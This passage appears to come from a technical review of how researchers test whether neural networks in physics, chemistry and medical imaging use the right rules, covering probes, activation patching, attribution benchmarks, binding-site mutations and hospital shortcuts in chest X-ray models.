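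Researchers often look inside a network with a linear probe. They record the network's activations, the numbers its internal components produce, for many inputs and fit a linear regression that predicts some quantity from them. An $R^2$ near 1 means that the activations encode the quantity, but the network may not use it. For example, suppose a network stores $r_1$ and $r_2$ and outputs their average. A probe can recover the velocity perfectly from the stored values, but raising $r_2$ by 1 and lowering $r_1$ by 1 changes the velocity without changing the output. Showing that a network uses a quantity therefore requires intervening on the activations.

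### A Doppler law inside a radar model

Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *LAWFUL*, intervened on a transformer that predicts what a radar would record as a person walks. (A transformer is a network whose attention heads select which parts of the input to combine.) The inputs are the positions of 53 markers on the walker's body, and the output is a spectrum, the strength of the echo at each frequency. A body part approaching the radar at velocity $v$ shifts the frequency of the echo by

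$$f=\frac{2v}{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength. At a wavelength of 5 cm, for example, 1 m/s gives a shift of 40 Hz. The training data listed neither $v$ nor $f$.

The team altered recorded walks by multiplying the part of each movement towards or away from the radar by a factor $\alpha$, leaving the sideways part alone. Under the Doppler law, the shift should also change by the factor $\alpha$. They reduced each predicted spectrum to its average frequency, measured the factor $m(\alpha)$ by which these averages changed, and computed a score that amounts to

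$$M=1-\frac{\sum_\alpha \big(m(\alpha)-\alpha\big)^2}{\sum_\alpha(\alpha-\bar\alpha)^2}$$

A perfect response scores 1. A network unaffected by the alteration would have $m=1$ throughout and score about −2.2 over the range tested. The transformer scored 0.988 on random walks, although it had trained only on walks in fixed directions. The score tests whether the network's frequencies are proportional to $v$, but not whether the constant is $2/\lambda$, because $m(\alpha)$ compares those frequencies with the network's own earlier ones. A network that predicted $3v/\lambda$ would also score 1, and its error would show only in a comparison with real radar spectra.

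The team used activation patching to find the components that carry the response. They ran the network on the original walk but replaced the activations of chosen components with those from the altered walk. If the output changes as it would if the whole input had changed, those components are enough to carry the response. The network has 18 components, half of which combine markers and half of which combine moments in time. The team started with no components, repeatedly added the one that helped most, and removed any that weren't needed. Recovering about 90% of the score took nine components, which the team calls a circuit, and seven of them combine moments in time.

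| Components given the altered activations | Score | Velocity encoded ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.99 | not reported |
| The nine in the circuit | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| The other nine | −2.5 | 0.35 |

The nine components outside the circuit encode a fair amount of information about velocity but account for almost none of the response. They would have seemed to contribute to the Doppler calculation if the team had used only a probe. When the team patched the circuit with activations from an unrelated stretch of walking, its score fell to about −2.1, so the good result depended on using activations from the matching walk, not just on which components the team patched.

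The circuit seems to obtain velocity by comparing moments in time. A probe finds almost no velocity information before the attention heads that deal with time ($R^2=0.02$). It reaches at most 0.21 on any single head in the circuit, but 0.76 on all of them together. Patching only where these heads attend recovered much more of the response than patching only the content they pass on. One head attends mostly to the earliest frames and another to the latest, as measuring a change would require. Chen, Parker and Arora suggest that the heads use longer gaps between frames for slower movements, but they did not test this directly.

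They also tested how far the response follows the law. The radar resolves speeds up to 2.6 m/s, and the fastest body-level speed in the training data was 2.24 m/s, so they tested $\alpha$ from −1.16 to 1.16. The network followed the law closely throughout this range. The circuit did too for positive $\alpha$, but it drifted from the law earlier for negative values, which reverse the walker's direction, so other components may help with the sign. Beyond the range, both departed from the law. The radar sets this limit, since the Doppler formula holds at far higher speeds. Because the range extends only 16% beyond the fastest training speed, the test gives little evidence about speeds outside the training data.

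Sideways motion should cause no Doppler shift, and the network responded to it only slightly. The team did not test several other changes, such as speeding up one limb. The average frequency also leaves out the finer structure of the spectrum, and the study covers only one linear law in one small network.

A more basic problem is that patching a whole component transfers everything in it, not just velocity. If a network responds correctly to velocity, some of its components must carry that response, even if the network never computes velocity as such. A more direct test would change only the combination of activations that the probe reads as velocity and check whether the predicted frequency shifts by the right amount.

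### Layers and features inside PINNs

PINNs have the law in their training loss, but that doesn't determine how they represent it. *A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs* describes GIIT, which looks for the layer most closely linked to each physical quantity. Patkhedkar and colleagues applied it to one trained PINN for Burgers' equation,

$$u_t+u\,u_x=\nu\,u_{xx}$$

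in which a wave in a fluid steepens into a shock while the viscosity $\nu$ smooths it. GIIT multiplies a layer's weights by slightly more than 1 and measures how much each quantity changes. The team repeated this 100 times with random factors and linked each quantity to the layer that most often had the largest effect.

Viscosity had the most consistent link to a single layer, which ranked first 69 times. But strengthening that layer usually moved the output in the opposite direction to the one physics predicts for a higher viscosity, so a large effect is not enough to identify a layer with a physical quantity. The PINN may still have learned the physics correctly. It trained at a single viscosity, so its training didn't require a part that could be strengthened to imitate a thicker fluid, and the effect of a constant can be spread over all the weights.

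The links also shifted between time periods. The PINN was trained on times from 0 to 1. When the team repeated the search on times from 0.5 to 0.8, only two of the seven quantities stayed linked to the same layer. Only one did between times 1 and 2, where the prediction error rose from 4% to 32%. Patkhedkar and colleagues conclude that a network's internal organisation can change before its output deteriorates. However, some of the shifts may be noise. The layer linked to the spatial gradient ranked as most influential 23 times out of 100 over the full period, and a different layer ranked first 22 times between 0.5 and 0.8. If all seven hidden layers were equally influential, each would rank first about 14 times. The later window also contains a different stage of the flow, so different layers could matter there even if the network's computation is sound. The study examined only one trained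 network, so it can't show how much the links would vary between training runs.

Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (*PHYSSAE*, 2026) searched for units smaller than layers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of directions from a large dictionary, with most of them inactive at any one point. Each direction is a candidate feature. They trained 18 PINNs on six problems: heat flow, Burgers' equation, the Allen–Cahn equation for moving interfaces, a Schrödinger equation, and a wave carried along at speed 1 and at speed 30. They correlated each feature's activity with physical quantities from separate reference solutions, so that the PINN's own errors could not inflate the match.

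The best match for each problem had a correlation between 0.69 and 0.95. The highest came from a PINN that had failed at the fast wave, with an error of 95%. One of its features followed $x-30t$, the quantity that stays constant as the wave moves, which Patil and colleagues take as a sign that the PINN had learned the equation's basic invariant. A simpler explanation is that the feature followed time, one of the PINN's two inputs. If $x$ runs from −1 to 1 and $t$ from 0 to 1, then $30t$ varies so much more than $x$ that a feature following time alone would correlate with $x-30t$ at 0.998 in absolute value.

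The team tested whether features matter by subtracting them from the last hidden layer. The output is a linear function of that layer, so removing feature $k$ changes it by

$$\Delta u(x,t)=z_k(x,t)\,\big(W_{\text{out}}\,d_k\big)$$

where $z_k$ is the feature's activity, $d_k$ its direction and $W_{\text{out}}$ the weights of the output layer. For a single output, the bracket is just a constant. The effect of removal therefore always appears exactly where the feature is active, whatever the network has learned. What could distinguish a feature the network uses from one it merely encodes is the size of the constant, which may be close to zero. But the main measure in *PHYSSAE* is how small an area contains 80% of the effect, and the constant cancels out of that.

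The comparison with other features is also inconclusive. Under the paper's definition, a negative difference means that the features matched to physics had more concentrated effects than similar unmatched ones. The difference was negative for only two of the six problems, yet the paper treats positive values as favourable. The experiments show that PINN activations contain patterns resembling physical quantities, but they give much weaker evidence that the PINNs use those patterns in their computation.

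### A planet predictor without Newton's force

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, examined how a network generalises when it learns a related task from little data. They avoided probes because probes can't show which of several encoded quantities a network uses. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 and could also generate long orbits accurately.

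If the transformer relied on Newtonian mechanics, it should learn quickly to predict gravitational force, which depends on the masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the distance $r$:

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

The team fine-tuned the network on 1% of the true forces on the planets of our solar system, but it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples. One was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include distance. For comparison, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that copies from the most similar known cases. The same search, applied to that method's predictions, found Newton's law in all five samples.

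That comparison favors the simple method, since the transformer saw only positions. A planet's mass, on which the force depends, can't be inferred from its path around a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose masses can be inferred from their motions, and the formula was still wrong. The failure to predict forces therefore looks real. The strange formulas are weaker evidence of what the transformer does instead, because a search fitted to poor predictions will return a strange formula whether or not the network contains any such rule.

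### Newton, Kepler and other valid descriptions

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the transformer's design caused the failure. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own code, initially random, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were close together. It learned this imperfectly, and a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the codes with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Errors in position also cause errors in distance and force.

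Liu and colleagues trained transformers on simpler orbits with continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions the network could see. Two should be enough for a network that calculates forces, because the next position is approximately

$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}-\Delta t^2\,\frac{GM\,\mathbf r_t}{|\mathbf r_t|^3}$$

where $M$ is the mass of the sun. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. A network that sees 100 positions has another option. It can fit an ellipse to them, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton explained why orbits are ellipses, and continue along the curve.

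When the networks were given two positions, their activations encoded the force with an $R^2$ of 0.999 and the shape of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.9. With 100 positions, the values were about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. Networks given more positions also made better forecasts, apparently because fitting a long curve averages out noise.

This account of what the networks learned is plausible, but it rests on linear probes, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Each quantity also partly implies the other. Every planet in their data orbits the same sun, so its position alone determines its acceleration, and two successive positions nearly determine the ellipse. A network could therefore encode either quantity well without using it. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, found a similar result when they trained planetary transformers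 to report physical quantities as well as positions. Training on angular momentum improved the forecasts, but in general, reporting a physical quantity more accurately did not guarantee better long forecasts.

Even if a network does fit ellipses, its method may be sound, because an ellipse follows exactly from Newton's law for a single planet orbiting a sun. Physicists also have equivalent formulations of mechanics based on energy instead of force, and a network that used one might fail a test for force. Newton's law determines how a planet's later positions depend on its earlier ones. It doesn't require any particular intermediate step, so a network that doesn't compute force doesn't necessarily violate the law.

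When positions are rounded, older ones can help a network that uses the law make better predictions. In exact data, the last two positions make all earlier ones redundant. But the coordinates in Vafa's experiment were rounded to bins about 0.014 times the distance from the Earth to the sun, and gravity bends the Earth's path by about 0.015 of that distance in a week, the shorter of the two intervals in the data. Two rounded positions therefore barely reveal the bend, and a check that treated older positions as irrelevant would wrongly flag a network for using them.

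The two methods would respond differently if a passing body gave the planet a sudden push. A network that calculates forces would need only two positions after the push to follow the new orbit, while a network that fits one ellipse to 100 positions would wrongly still be using points from the old orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that force-based networks would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

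Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves from the board game Othello and then fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one, so the networks had learned enough for their original task. On new tasks, such as judging which player had more pieces, the networks that generalised more consistently with the true board tended to do better. The correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.97 but were based on only a handful of networks.

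## Molecules with known binding rules

Drug developers train networks to predict which small molecules will bind to a given protein. Binding usually depends on a few groups of atoms, and chemists hope that attributions can show which ones. For most proteins, nobody knows all the groups that matter, so chemists have nothing to compare the attributions with. Some researchers therefore make up a binding rule, label real molecules according to it and train a network on the labels. The rule is a complete domain law because it produced every label.

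### Sixteen invented rules

*Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (McCloskey, Taly and colleagues, 2018) defines 16 binding rules from ten common chemical groups. Under rule 9, a molecule binds if it contains a primary amine (a nitrogen with two hydrogens), an ether (an oxygen between two carbons) and a phenyl (a ring of six carbons attached at one corner). Other rules require a group to be absent. The team took molecules from ZINC12, a public database, and chose equal numbers with each combination of a rule's groups, so for rule 9, molecules with an amine and an ether but no phenyl were as common as molecules with all three.

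The team trained two kinds of graph network, which treat a molecule as a set of atoms that exchange information. They scored the atoms with integrated gradients, using an all-zero input as the baseline. Their measure, the *attribution-AUC*, is the chance that a random atom named in the rule scores higher than a random other atom in the same molecule. Suppose two atoms named in the rule score 0.50 and 0.10, and four others score 0.30, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The rule's atoms score higher in seven of the eight pairings, so the attribution-AUC is 0.88. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. For groups that must be absent, the team first reversed the signs of the scores.

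| Rule | Attribution-AUC, graph convolution | Attribution-AUC, message passing |
|---|---|---|
| Naphthalene | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| No primary amine | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| Fluorine and carbonyl | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Primary amine, ether and phenyl (rule 9) | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Both networks predicted binding almost perfectly under all four rules, with AUCs of at least 0.99 (0.995 for graph convolution under rule 9), but their attributions matched only the simple rules well.

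### Altering the molecules

A low attribution-AUC could mean that the network had not learned the rule, or that it had but integrated gradients misdescribed it. McCloskey and colleagues tested which was true by altering atoms that scored highly but weren't part of the rule. One molecule that satisfied rule 9 had a predicted binding probability of 0.97, with high scores on several ring atoms outside the rule. When the team changed those atoms and inserted a carbon between them and the amine, the predicted probability fell to 0.20, even though the molecule still had an amine, an ether and a phenyl.

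A network that followed rule 9 would have kept its prediction for the altered molecule. The changed prediction therefore proves that the network was at fault, without relying on integrated gradients. McCloskey and colleagues found at least one such molecule for every rule whose attribution-AUC was not high. Checking the attributions against the known binding rules exposed the networks' wrong reasons, and the altered molecules confirmed that they were wrong.

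The evidence that the attributions were accurate is more indirect. The team used them to find changes that fooled the networks, but did not report how often random changes of the same size would have fooled them too. The team also did not report a similar search for the rules with high attribution-AUCs, so the experiment does not show how many faulty networks the check would miss.

The team also tested a plausible rule. They hypothesised that molecules bind to the protein ADRB2 if they contain a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain leading to a charged amine. They relabelled 15,224 molecules from an existing ADRB2 dataset by this rule and trained a network, which reached a model AUC of 1.0 but an attribution-AUC of 0.11. Only the charged amine consistently received high attribution scores. When they altered a binder so that it broke the rule, its predicted probability of binding fell only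 from 0.999 to 0.995. This suggests that the dataset contained too few molecules with the amine but without the rest of the pattern. Chemists can run this test before they trust a model of real binding. If a network can't learn a hypothesised rule from a dataset with perfect labels, it probably won't learn the rule from noisy measurements on the same molecules.

### Correlated groups and matched inactive molecules

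*Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening* (Sundar and Colwell, 2020) investigates where such errors come from. Sundar and Colwell invented four binding rules, each requiring a molecule to contain three groups. They used simpler models, which receive each molecule as a fingerprint. A fingerprint is a list of 2,048 yes-or-no entries recording which small substructures the molecule contains. To explain a prediction, they searched for a set of entries that was enough to reproduce it. The explanations more often missed atoms that mattered when the model was a logistic regression, and more often included atoms that didn't matter when it was a random forest.

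One rule required an alkyne (two carbons joined by a triple bond), a benzene ring and a hydroxyl (an oxygen with one hydrogen). Every binder had a benzene ring, but the ring was not among the 20 features most correlated with binding, probably because many non-binders have it too. If, for example, 70% of non-binders had a benzene ring and only 2% had an alkyne, a model that checked only for the alkyne would classify every binder and 98% of non-binders correctly. Checking for the ring as well would improve its accuracy very little.

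Sundar and Colwell therefore added *fragment-matched decoys*, inactive molecules that contain some but not all of the required groups. If a decoy has the alkyne and the hydroxyl, only the missing ring shows that it doesn't bind. With these decoys in the training data, the attributions missed fewer of the rule's atoms.

Models trained with the decoys still credited the wrong atoms. Ethers, for example, scored highly although they aren't part of the rule. In ZINC12, ethers often occur together with benzene rings and alkynes, so molecules selected for those two groups tend to contain ethers too. When Sundar and Colwell corrected for how often groups occur together in the whole database, the strongest remaining correlations were between the rule's three groups. They could still construct molecules that the models trained with decoys misclassified. This fits the result for rule 9, where McCloskey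 and colleagues had balanced the groups named in the rule but not the many other groups that occur with them.

### Explaining a network that is known to be right

When an explanation method scores low on a trained network, the cause may be the network rather than the method. *WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) removed this uncertainty by setting the weights of 14 graph networks by hand, so that each detects one chemical pattern. The networks made no errors on millions of molecules. With one version of the output layer, integrated gradients ranked all of the pattern's atoms above all other atoms in every molecule tested for 11 of the 14 networks.

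The team also built a more conventional graph network by hand to detect fluorine and a carbonyl (a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen), a pair McCloskey and colleagues had also used. The network made no errors on a million molecules, but integrated gradients scored only 0.71 on it. The method credited the fluorine and the carbonyl's carbon but not the oxygen or the atom next to the fluorine, although the network needs those two as well. The network represents oxygen by a row of zeros, which is also the baseline, so the oxygen doesn't differ from the baseline and the formula gives it no credit.

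This is a false alarm on a network that follows the rule. An explanation that ranked two of the four atoms first and tied the other two with the irrelevant atoms would score 0.75. Under the 2018 definition, which doesn't count fluorine's neighbour, it would score 0.83. That is not far above the 0.77 McCloskey and colleagues found for their graph convolution network, so a score this size is weak evidence against a network until somebody alters the molecules. Matuszek and colleagues caution that their networks show which failures can happen but not how common they are in trained networks.

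They also built two networks that detect a carbon with one hydrogen and a double-bonded oxygen. The networks give the same answer for every real molecule but have different attributions. Integrated gradients was perfect on the original network, but on the second, which adds redundant steps, it was perfect for only 7.6% of molecules. The two networks' outputs differ along the path that integrated gradients uses from the baseline to the molecule, where atoms are only partly present.

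Molecules without the pattern are harder to score. Under rule 9, a molecule with an amine and an ether but no phenyl is a non-binder because it lacks the ring, and no score on the atoms present can show that. McCloskey and colleagues included non-binders in their averages, and 94% of the relabelled ADRB2 molecules were non-binders. The very low score of 0.11 may therefore partly reflect molecules for which the correct attribution is unclear.

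Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, score the two cases separately. Their benchmark has 50,000 drug-like molecules and seven tasks, such as finding boron atoms or counting rings. Where the pattern is present, they compute an AUC over atoms as before. Where it is absent, they check that no atom's score stands out. Integrated gradients averaged 0.85 on the first test but passed the second for only 39% of molecules. However, a faithful explanation can also fail the second test. In the hand-built fluorine-and-carbonyl network, fluorine alone raises the output, though not enough for a positive answer, so an explanation should highlight fluorine even when the full pattern is absent.

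Proszewska and colleagues tested whether their networks used the patterns by replacing the relevant atoms with carbon and keeping the original labels. A network that followed the rule would then find no positives, so its F1 score, which reflects both missed and false positives, would fall to zero. The score fell from 99.8% to 0% for boron and from 99.3% to 8.6% for indole, a pair of fused rings. For a set of 480 patterns that often cause misleading laboratory results, it fell less, from 94% to 40%, so that network must also use other atoms or the carbon skeleton that the replacement leaves in place.

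The replacement test cannot reveal whether a network requires something irrelevant as well as the pattern, because such a network would also fall to zero. Finding that fault requires keeping the pattern and changing its surroundings, as McCloskey and colleagues did. Proszewska and colleagues did something similar with molecules made of randomly combined atoms, in which their networks still recognised boron, phosphorus, halogens and indole almost perfectly.

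### Real screening data and expert annotations

Invented rules are much simpler than real binding. *Meaningful machine learning models and machine-learned pharmacophores from fragment screening campaigns* (Poelking, Chessari and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the judgement of molecular modellers. In a fragment screen, chemists soak very small molecules into protein crystals and use X-rays to see which ones bind and where. Before any machine learning, the modellers examined these structures and marked the atoms they thought were responsible for binding.

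The team overlaid the molecules that bind at each site and compared a map of the experts' marks with a map of the model's attributions. The correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.95 and had little to do with predictive accuracy. The model for the site with the highest correlation, 0.95, had an AUC of only 0.77, while a model with an AUC of 0.89 had a correlation of 0.74. Poelking and colleagues suggest that a simple feature such as an acid group is easy for both experts and models to identify, but doesn't explain why other molecules with an acid group fail to bind.

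These annotations are better informed than most expectations about a model, because the experts could see each molecule in its pocket. But they are still opinions, so a disagreement might be the experts' mistake. Some of the correlation could also arise simply because the maps share the same overlaid atoms. In a second comparison, which didn't depend on the experts, high-scoring atoms from different molecules clustered in the same places far more than they did when the scores were shuffled, even though the models never received the molecules' positions in the pocket.

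When the team used untested molecules from another library instead of molecules that had failed to bind in an experiment, the models' AUCs rose almost to 1, but the high-scoring atoms clustered less. The models may have learned to tell the two libraries apart, which is easier than predicting binding.

A looser check is whether high-scoring atoms touch the protein. *Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs’ Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions* (2026) reports that they tend to under four attribution methods. But many atoms of a bound drug touch the protein, so this check rules out far fewer explanations than a binding rule does.

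### Binding sites that can no longer bind

Newer models, called *co-folding* models, predict the three-dimensional structure of a protein together with the molecule bound to it. AlphaFold3, the best-known example, predicts the position of the bound molecule very accurately on standard tests. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested whether this accuracy depends on the forces between the atoms. They changed the binding site so that the usual position should become impossible, then checked whether the prediction changed. They did not use attributions.

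Their main example was CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They tried three ways of replacing all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch ATP. They also ran physical simulations to estimate how likely ATP was to stay bound.

| Replacement | Probability of ATP staying bound in simulation | Predictions of four co-folding models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | All close to the known position |
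| Glycine, which has almost no side chain | 0.42 | All keep the usual position |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | 0.00 | Two keep ATP fully inside the site; the others move it but stay near |
| Amino acids with dissimilar properties | 0.00 | ATP stays in the site |

Some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms, which no real structure can have. On a standard set of 285 complexes, AlphaFold3 kept the original position in more than half of the cases it had predicted correctly before the change.

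The glycine result is weaker evidence than the other two. Masters and colleagues had expected ATP to leave the emptied site, but their simulation shows that it would often stay, partly because it still touches the protein's backbone, so a model that keeps ATP there is not clearly wrong. A test in which they added methyl groups to glucose to weaken its binding to another protein has a similar problem. The model Chai-1 moved the glucose away after the first methyl group, which they describe as the expected response. In the simulation, however, the probability of staying bound was still 0.81 at that point and dropped sharply only after the second, so Chai-1 apparently moved the glucose too early.

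Co-folding models also have to place the molecule somewhere, even if it wouldn't bind. The old pocket may then be a reasonable guess, but a prediction with overlapping atoms is still unreasonable.

The failures may occur because co-folding models receive sequences and structures of related proteins as well as the protein itself. Masters and colleagues point out that a search for related proteins will probably return the same results after a few amino acids have changed, so much of the input stays the same. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) shows the problem without artificial mutations. It compared AlphaFold3's predictions with measured structures of proteins that differ by one amino acid, and AlphaFold3 failed to predict the change where the mutation strongly altered the structure.

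Results for Boltz-2, a newer model that also predicts how strongly a molecule binds, are more mixed. *Benchmarking Boltz-2 for relative kinase-inhibitor interaction patterns across conformational states* (2026) tested it on drugs that block kinases, a family of proteins that includes CDK2, and on mutations that make kinases resistant. Its predictions correlated with measured binding strengths at about 0.81, compared with 0.53 for using each drug's average. In *BoltzOmics* (2026), which covers other proteins, the correlation was about 0.75 for normal proteins but only 0.48 to 0.60 for mutants, where conventional docking programs reached about 0.4. A model that ignored mutations would be unlikely to do this well on the resistance mutations, but the drop for mutants suggests that Boltz-2 relies partly on similarity to proteins it saw in training. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand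 cofolding methods* (2026) likewise found that co-folding accuracy correlates strongly with similarity to the training data.

*What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) examines both the common and the rare structures that Boltz-2 generates. When Boltz-2 modelled the protein p38α with one drug, it placed the drug in the protein's main pocket in 99.97% of structures. When it modelled the protein with a second drug that competes for this pocket, it placed the first drug in another pocket in 99.99% of structures, as in real crystals. The move could be a response to physical crowding, but the model may have memorised it, because the training data contained closely matching structures. For chignolin, a very small protein, Boltz-2 gave the unfolded state a probability of 0.0025%, while experiments put it at about 45%. Hasyim concludes that the model has learned some physics and memorised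 some structures.

Memorisation also limits how long a test stays useful. Masters and colleagues chose a structure of the protein MEK1 because none of their four models had trained on it. Boltz-2 predicted the same complex accurately, but its training data extend past that structure's release, so Hasyim thinks the prediction was probably memorised.

### What each test needs to know

Scoring attributions requires a complete list of the atoms that matter, because a model that rightly relies on an unlisted atom will seem to be using a shortcut. The clearest results therefore come from invented rules. Testing a model by changing a binding site requires knowing only one reliable consequence of physics, such as that a pocket full of bulky side chains has no room for ATP, rather than how much each amino acid contributes. That consequence is still easy to misjudge, as the glycine experiment showed,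 so a simulation or measurement is needed to confirm it.

Attributions can point to a dependence that nobody suspected. A molecule can be altered in far too many ways to try them all, and McCloskey and colleagues used the scores to choose which ring atoms to change. Altering binding sites can reveal that a model lacks a dependence it should have, and an unfaithful attribution can't distort the result. But it doesn't show what the model uses instead. The suspicion about related proteins, for instance, is still untested. An analyst could test it by leaving the binding site alone and replacing only the related sequences and structures. If the molecule then moved, the model would be relying on the relatives. If it didn't move, the explanation would have to lie elsewhere, perhaps in the rest of the protein's own sequence.

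## Chest X-rays and the rule that evidence must lie in the anatomy

Nobody can list every pixel that matters in a chest X-ray, the way the inventor of a binding rule can list every atom that matters, because pneumonia can appear in any part of either lung and looks different in each patient. The anatomical rule is only that evidence for a lung disease should lie in the lungs or right next to them. To apply this rule, an analyst displays a network's attribution scores as a heatmap over the X-ray and checks whether the bright areas fall inside an outline of the lungs.

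The rule works best against shortcuts near the edge of the image, because it cannot exclude shortcuts inside the outline of the anatomy. Its best-known success involved several shortcuts near the edge.

### Covid-19 detectors that recognised the source of an image

In 2020, several groups reported networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way on the same kind of data. Their positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from figures in scientific papers and websites, and their negative images came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two collections would therefore separate patients with Covid-19 from those without.

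Janizek explains in an account by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that such data let a network recognise which dataset an X-ray came from without learning anything about the disease. Existing methods of correcting for a shortcut fail when it is perfectly correlated with the diagnosis, because no training example has one without the other.

When the team tested the networks on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. The team also trained networks on the Valencian images, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positives and negatives came from one region and one research team. But these networks also did well on new images from the same source and poorly on the first dataset. The Valencian negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several, over different periods, which may have left enough differences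 for the networks to exploit.

The networks' complexity did not explain the drop, since simpler networks had the same problem. The Valencian labels came from laboratory tests, so some of those patients may have had no visible signs of disease, but the gap remained when the team counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of Covid-19. Still, the size of the drop does not exactly measure reliance on shortcuts, because a network trained on so few positive examples may also learn the real signs too poorly to recognise them in images that another hospital has processed differently.

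To find out what the networks were using, the team made heatmaps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. The baselines were X-rays of patients without Covid-19, so each heatmap showed why the network scored an image differently from typical negative ones. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted laterality markers, arrows that appeared only in the collection of published figures, or the edges of the image. The heatmap for one positive image highlighted only the diaphragm, which radiologists do not routinely use to assess Covid-19.

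The researchers also generated counterfactual images, which show how an X-ray might look if it belonged to the other group. They trained one network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and another to do the reverse, with a penalty if converting an image and then converting it back did not restore the original. The converters made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed laterality markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. The Covid-19 networks reliably assigned a converted image to its new group, so the changes must have included features that those networks used. The test cannot show which ones, because the converters learned from the two image collections and not from the Covid-19 networks.

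Editing single features gave more specific evidence. In one pair of images, giving the negative image the positive image's laterality marker multiplied the network's odds of Covid-19 by about a million. Only four of 1,000 random patch swaps raised the odds more. In another image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold.

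The fall in performance on external tests showed that something was wrong and roughly how much of the performance depended on it. The heatmaps and converted images suggested which features were responsible, and the edits confirmed two of them. Nobody measured how much of the accuracy each shortcut accounted for.

External testing might understate the problem, because some shortcuts also work on the external data. The heatmaps had drawn attention to patient positioning, which the team found differed between positive and negative patients in both datasets, so a network could exploit it in Valencia too. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease. That is plausible, but they infer it from the half of the performance lost in external testing and an unknown share of the rest. The team also had to examine heatmaps for many images to learn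 much from them. Janizek told the Allen School that a network may appear to behave well if one looks at only a handful of X-rays.

### Hospital cues inside the lungs

An earlier study suggests that hospital-specific cues also appear away from the edges of an image. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% of images had a pneumonia label, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. On new images from both sources combined, the network had an AUC of 0.931, but ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Within each hospital, where that ranking is useless, the network scored only 0.805 and 0.733. It scored 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

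The team then varied how well a patient's hospital predicted the diagnosis. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied between sets.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC on new images from these hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
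| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Unequal disease rates improved the networks' results at the familiar hospitals but not in Indiana. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than an ordinary fall in accuracy at a new hospital, because the researchers changed how useful the shortcut was while keeping the overall disease rate the same. It is less certain whether unequal rates also made the networks worse in Indiana, since only 39 images there showed pneumonia.

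Another network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but the token wasn't the only cue. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. An outline of the lungs would include many of these regions. But the count may be too high because a region over the lung may carry traces of the token, just as a mask-trained classifier can carry edge information into its lung features.

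A result from within Mount Sinai avoids this difficulty. A network separated X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 images. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours, so air looked white instead of black. Inversion changes every pixel in the lungs. It could also help a network predict pneumonia, which was more common on the wards (41% against 33%). The researchers noticed the difference only after looking through the images.

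Covid-19 data contained similar cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that sharpness and contrast differed between positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early open collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. A network could detect either cue from lung tissue alone, and its heatmap would then satisfy the anatomical rule.

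### Chest drains

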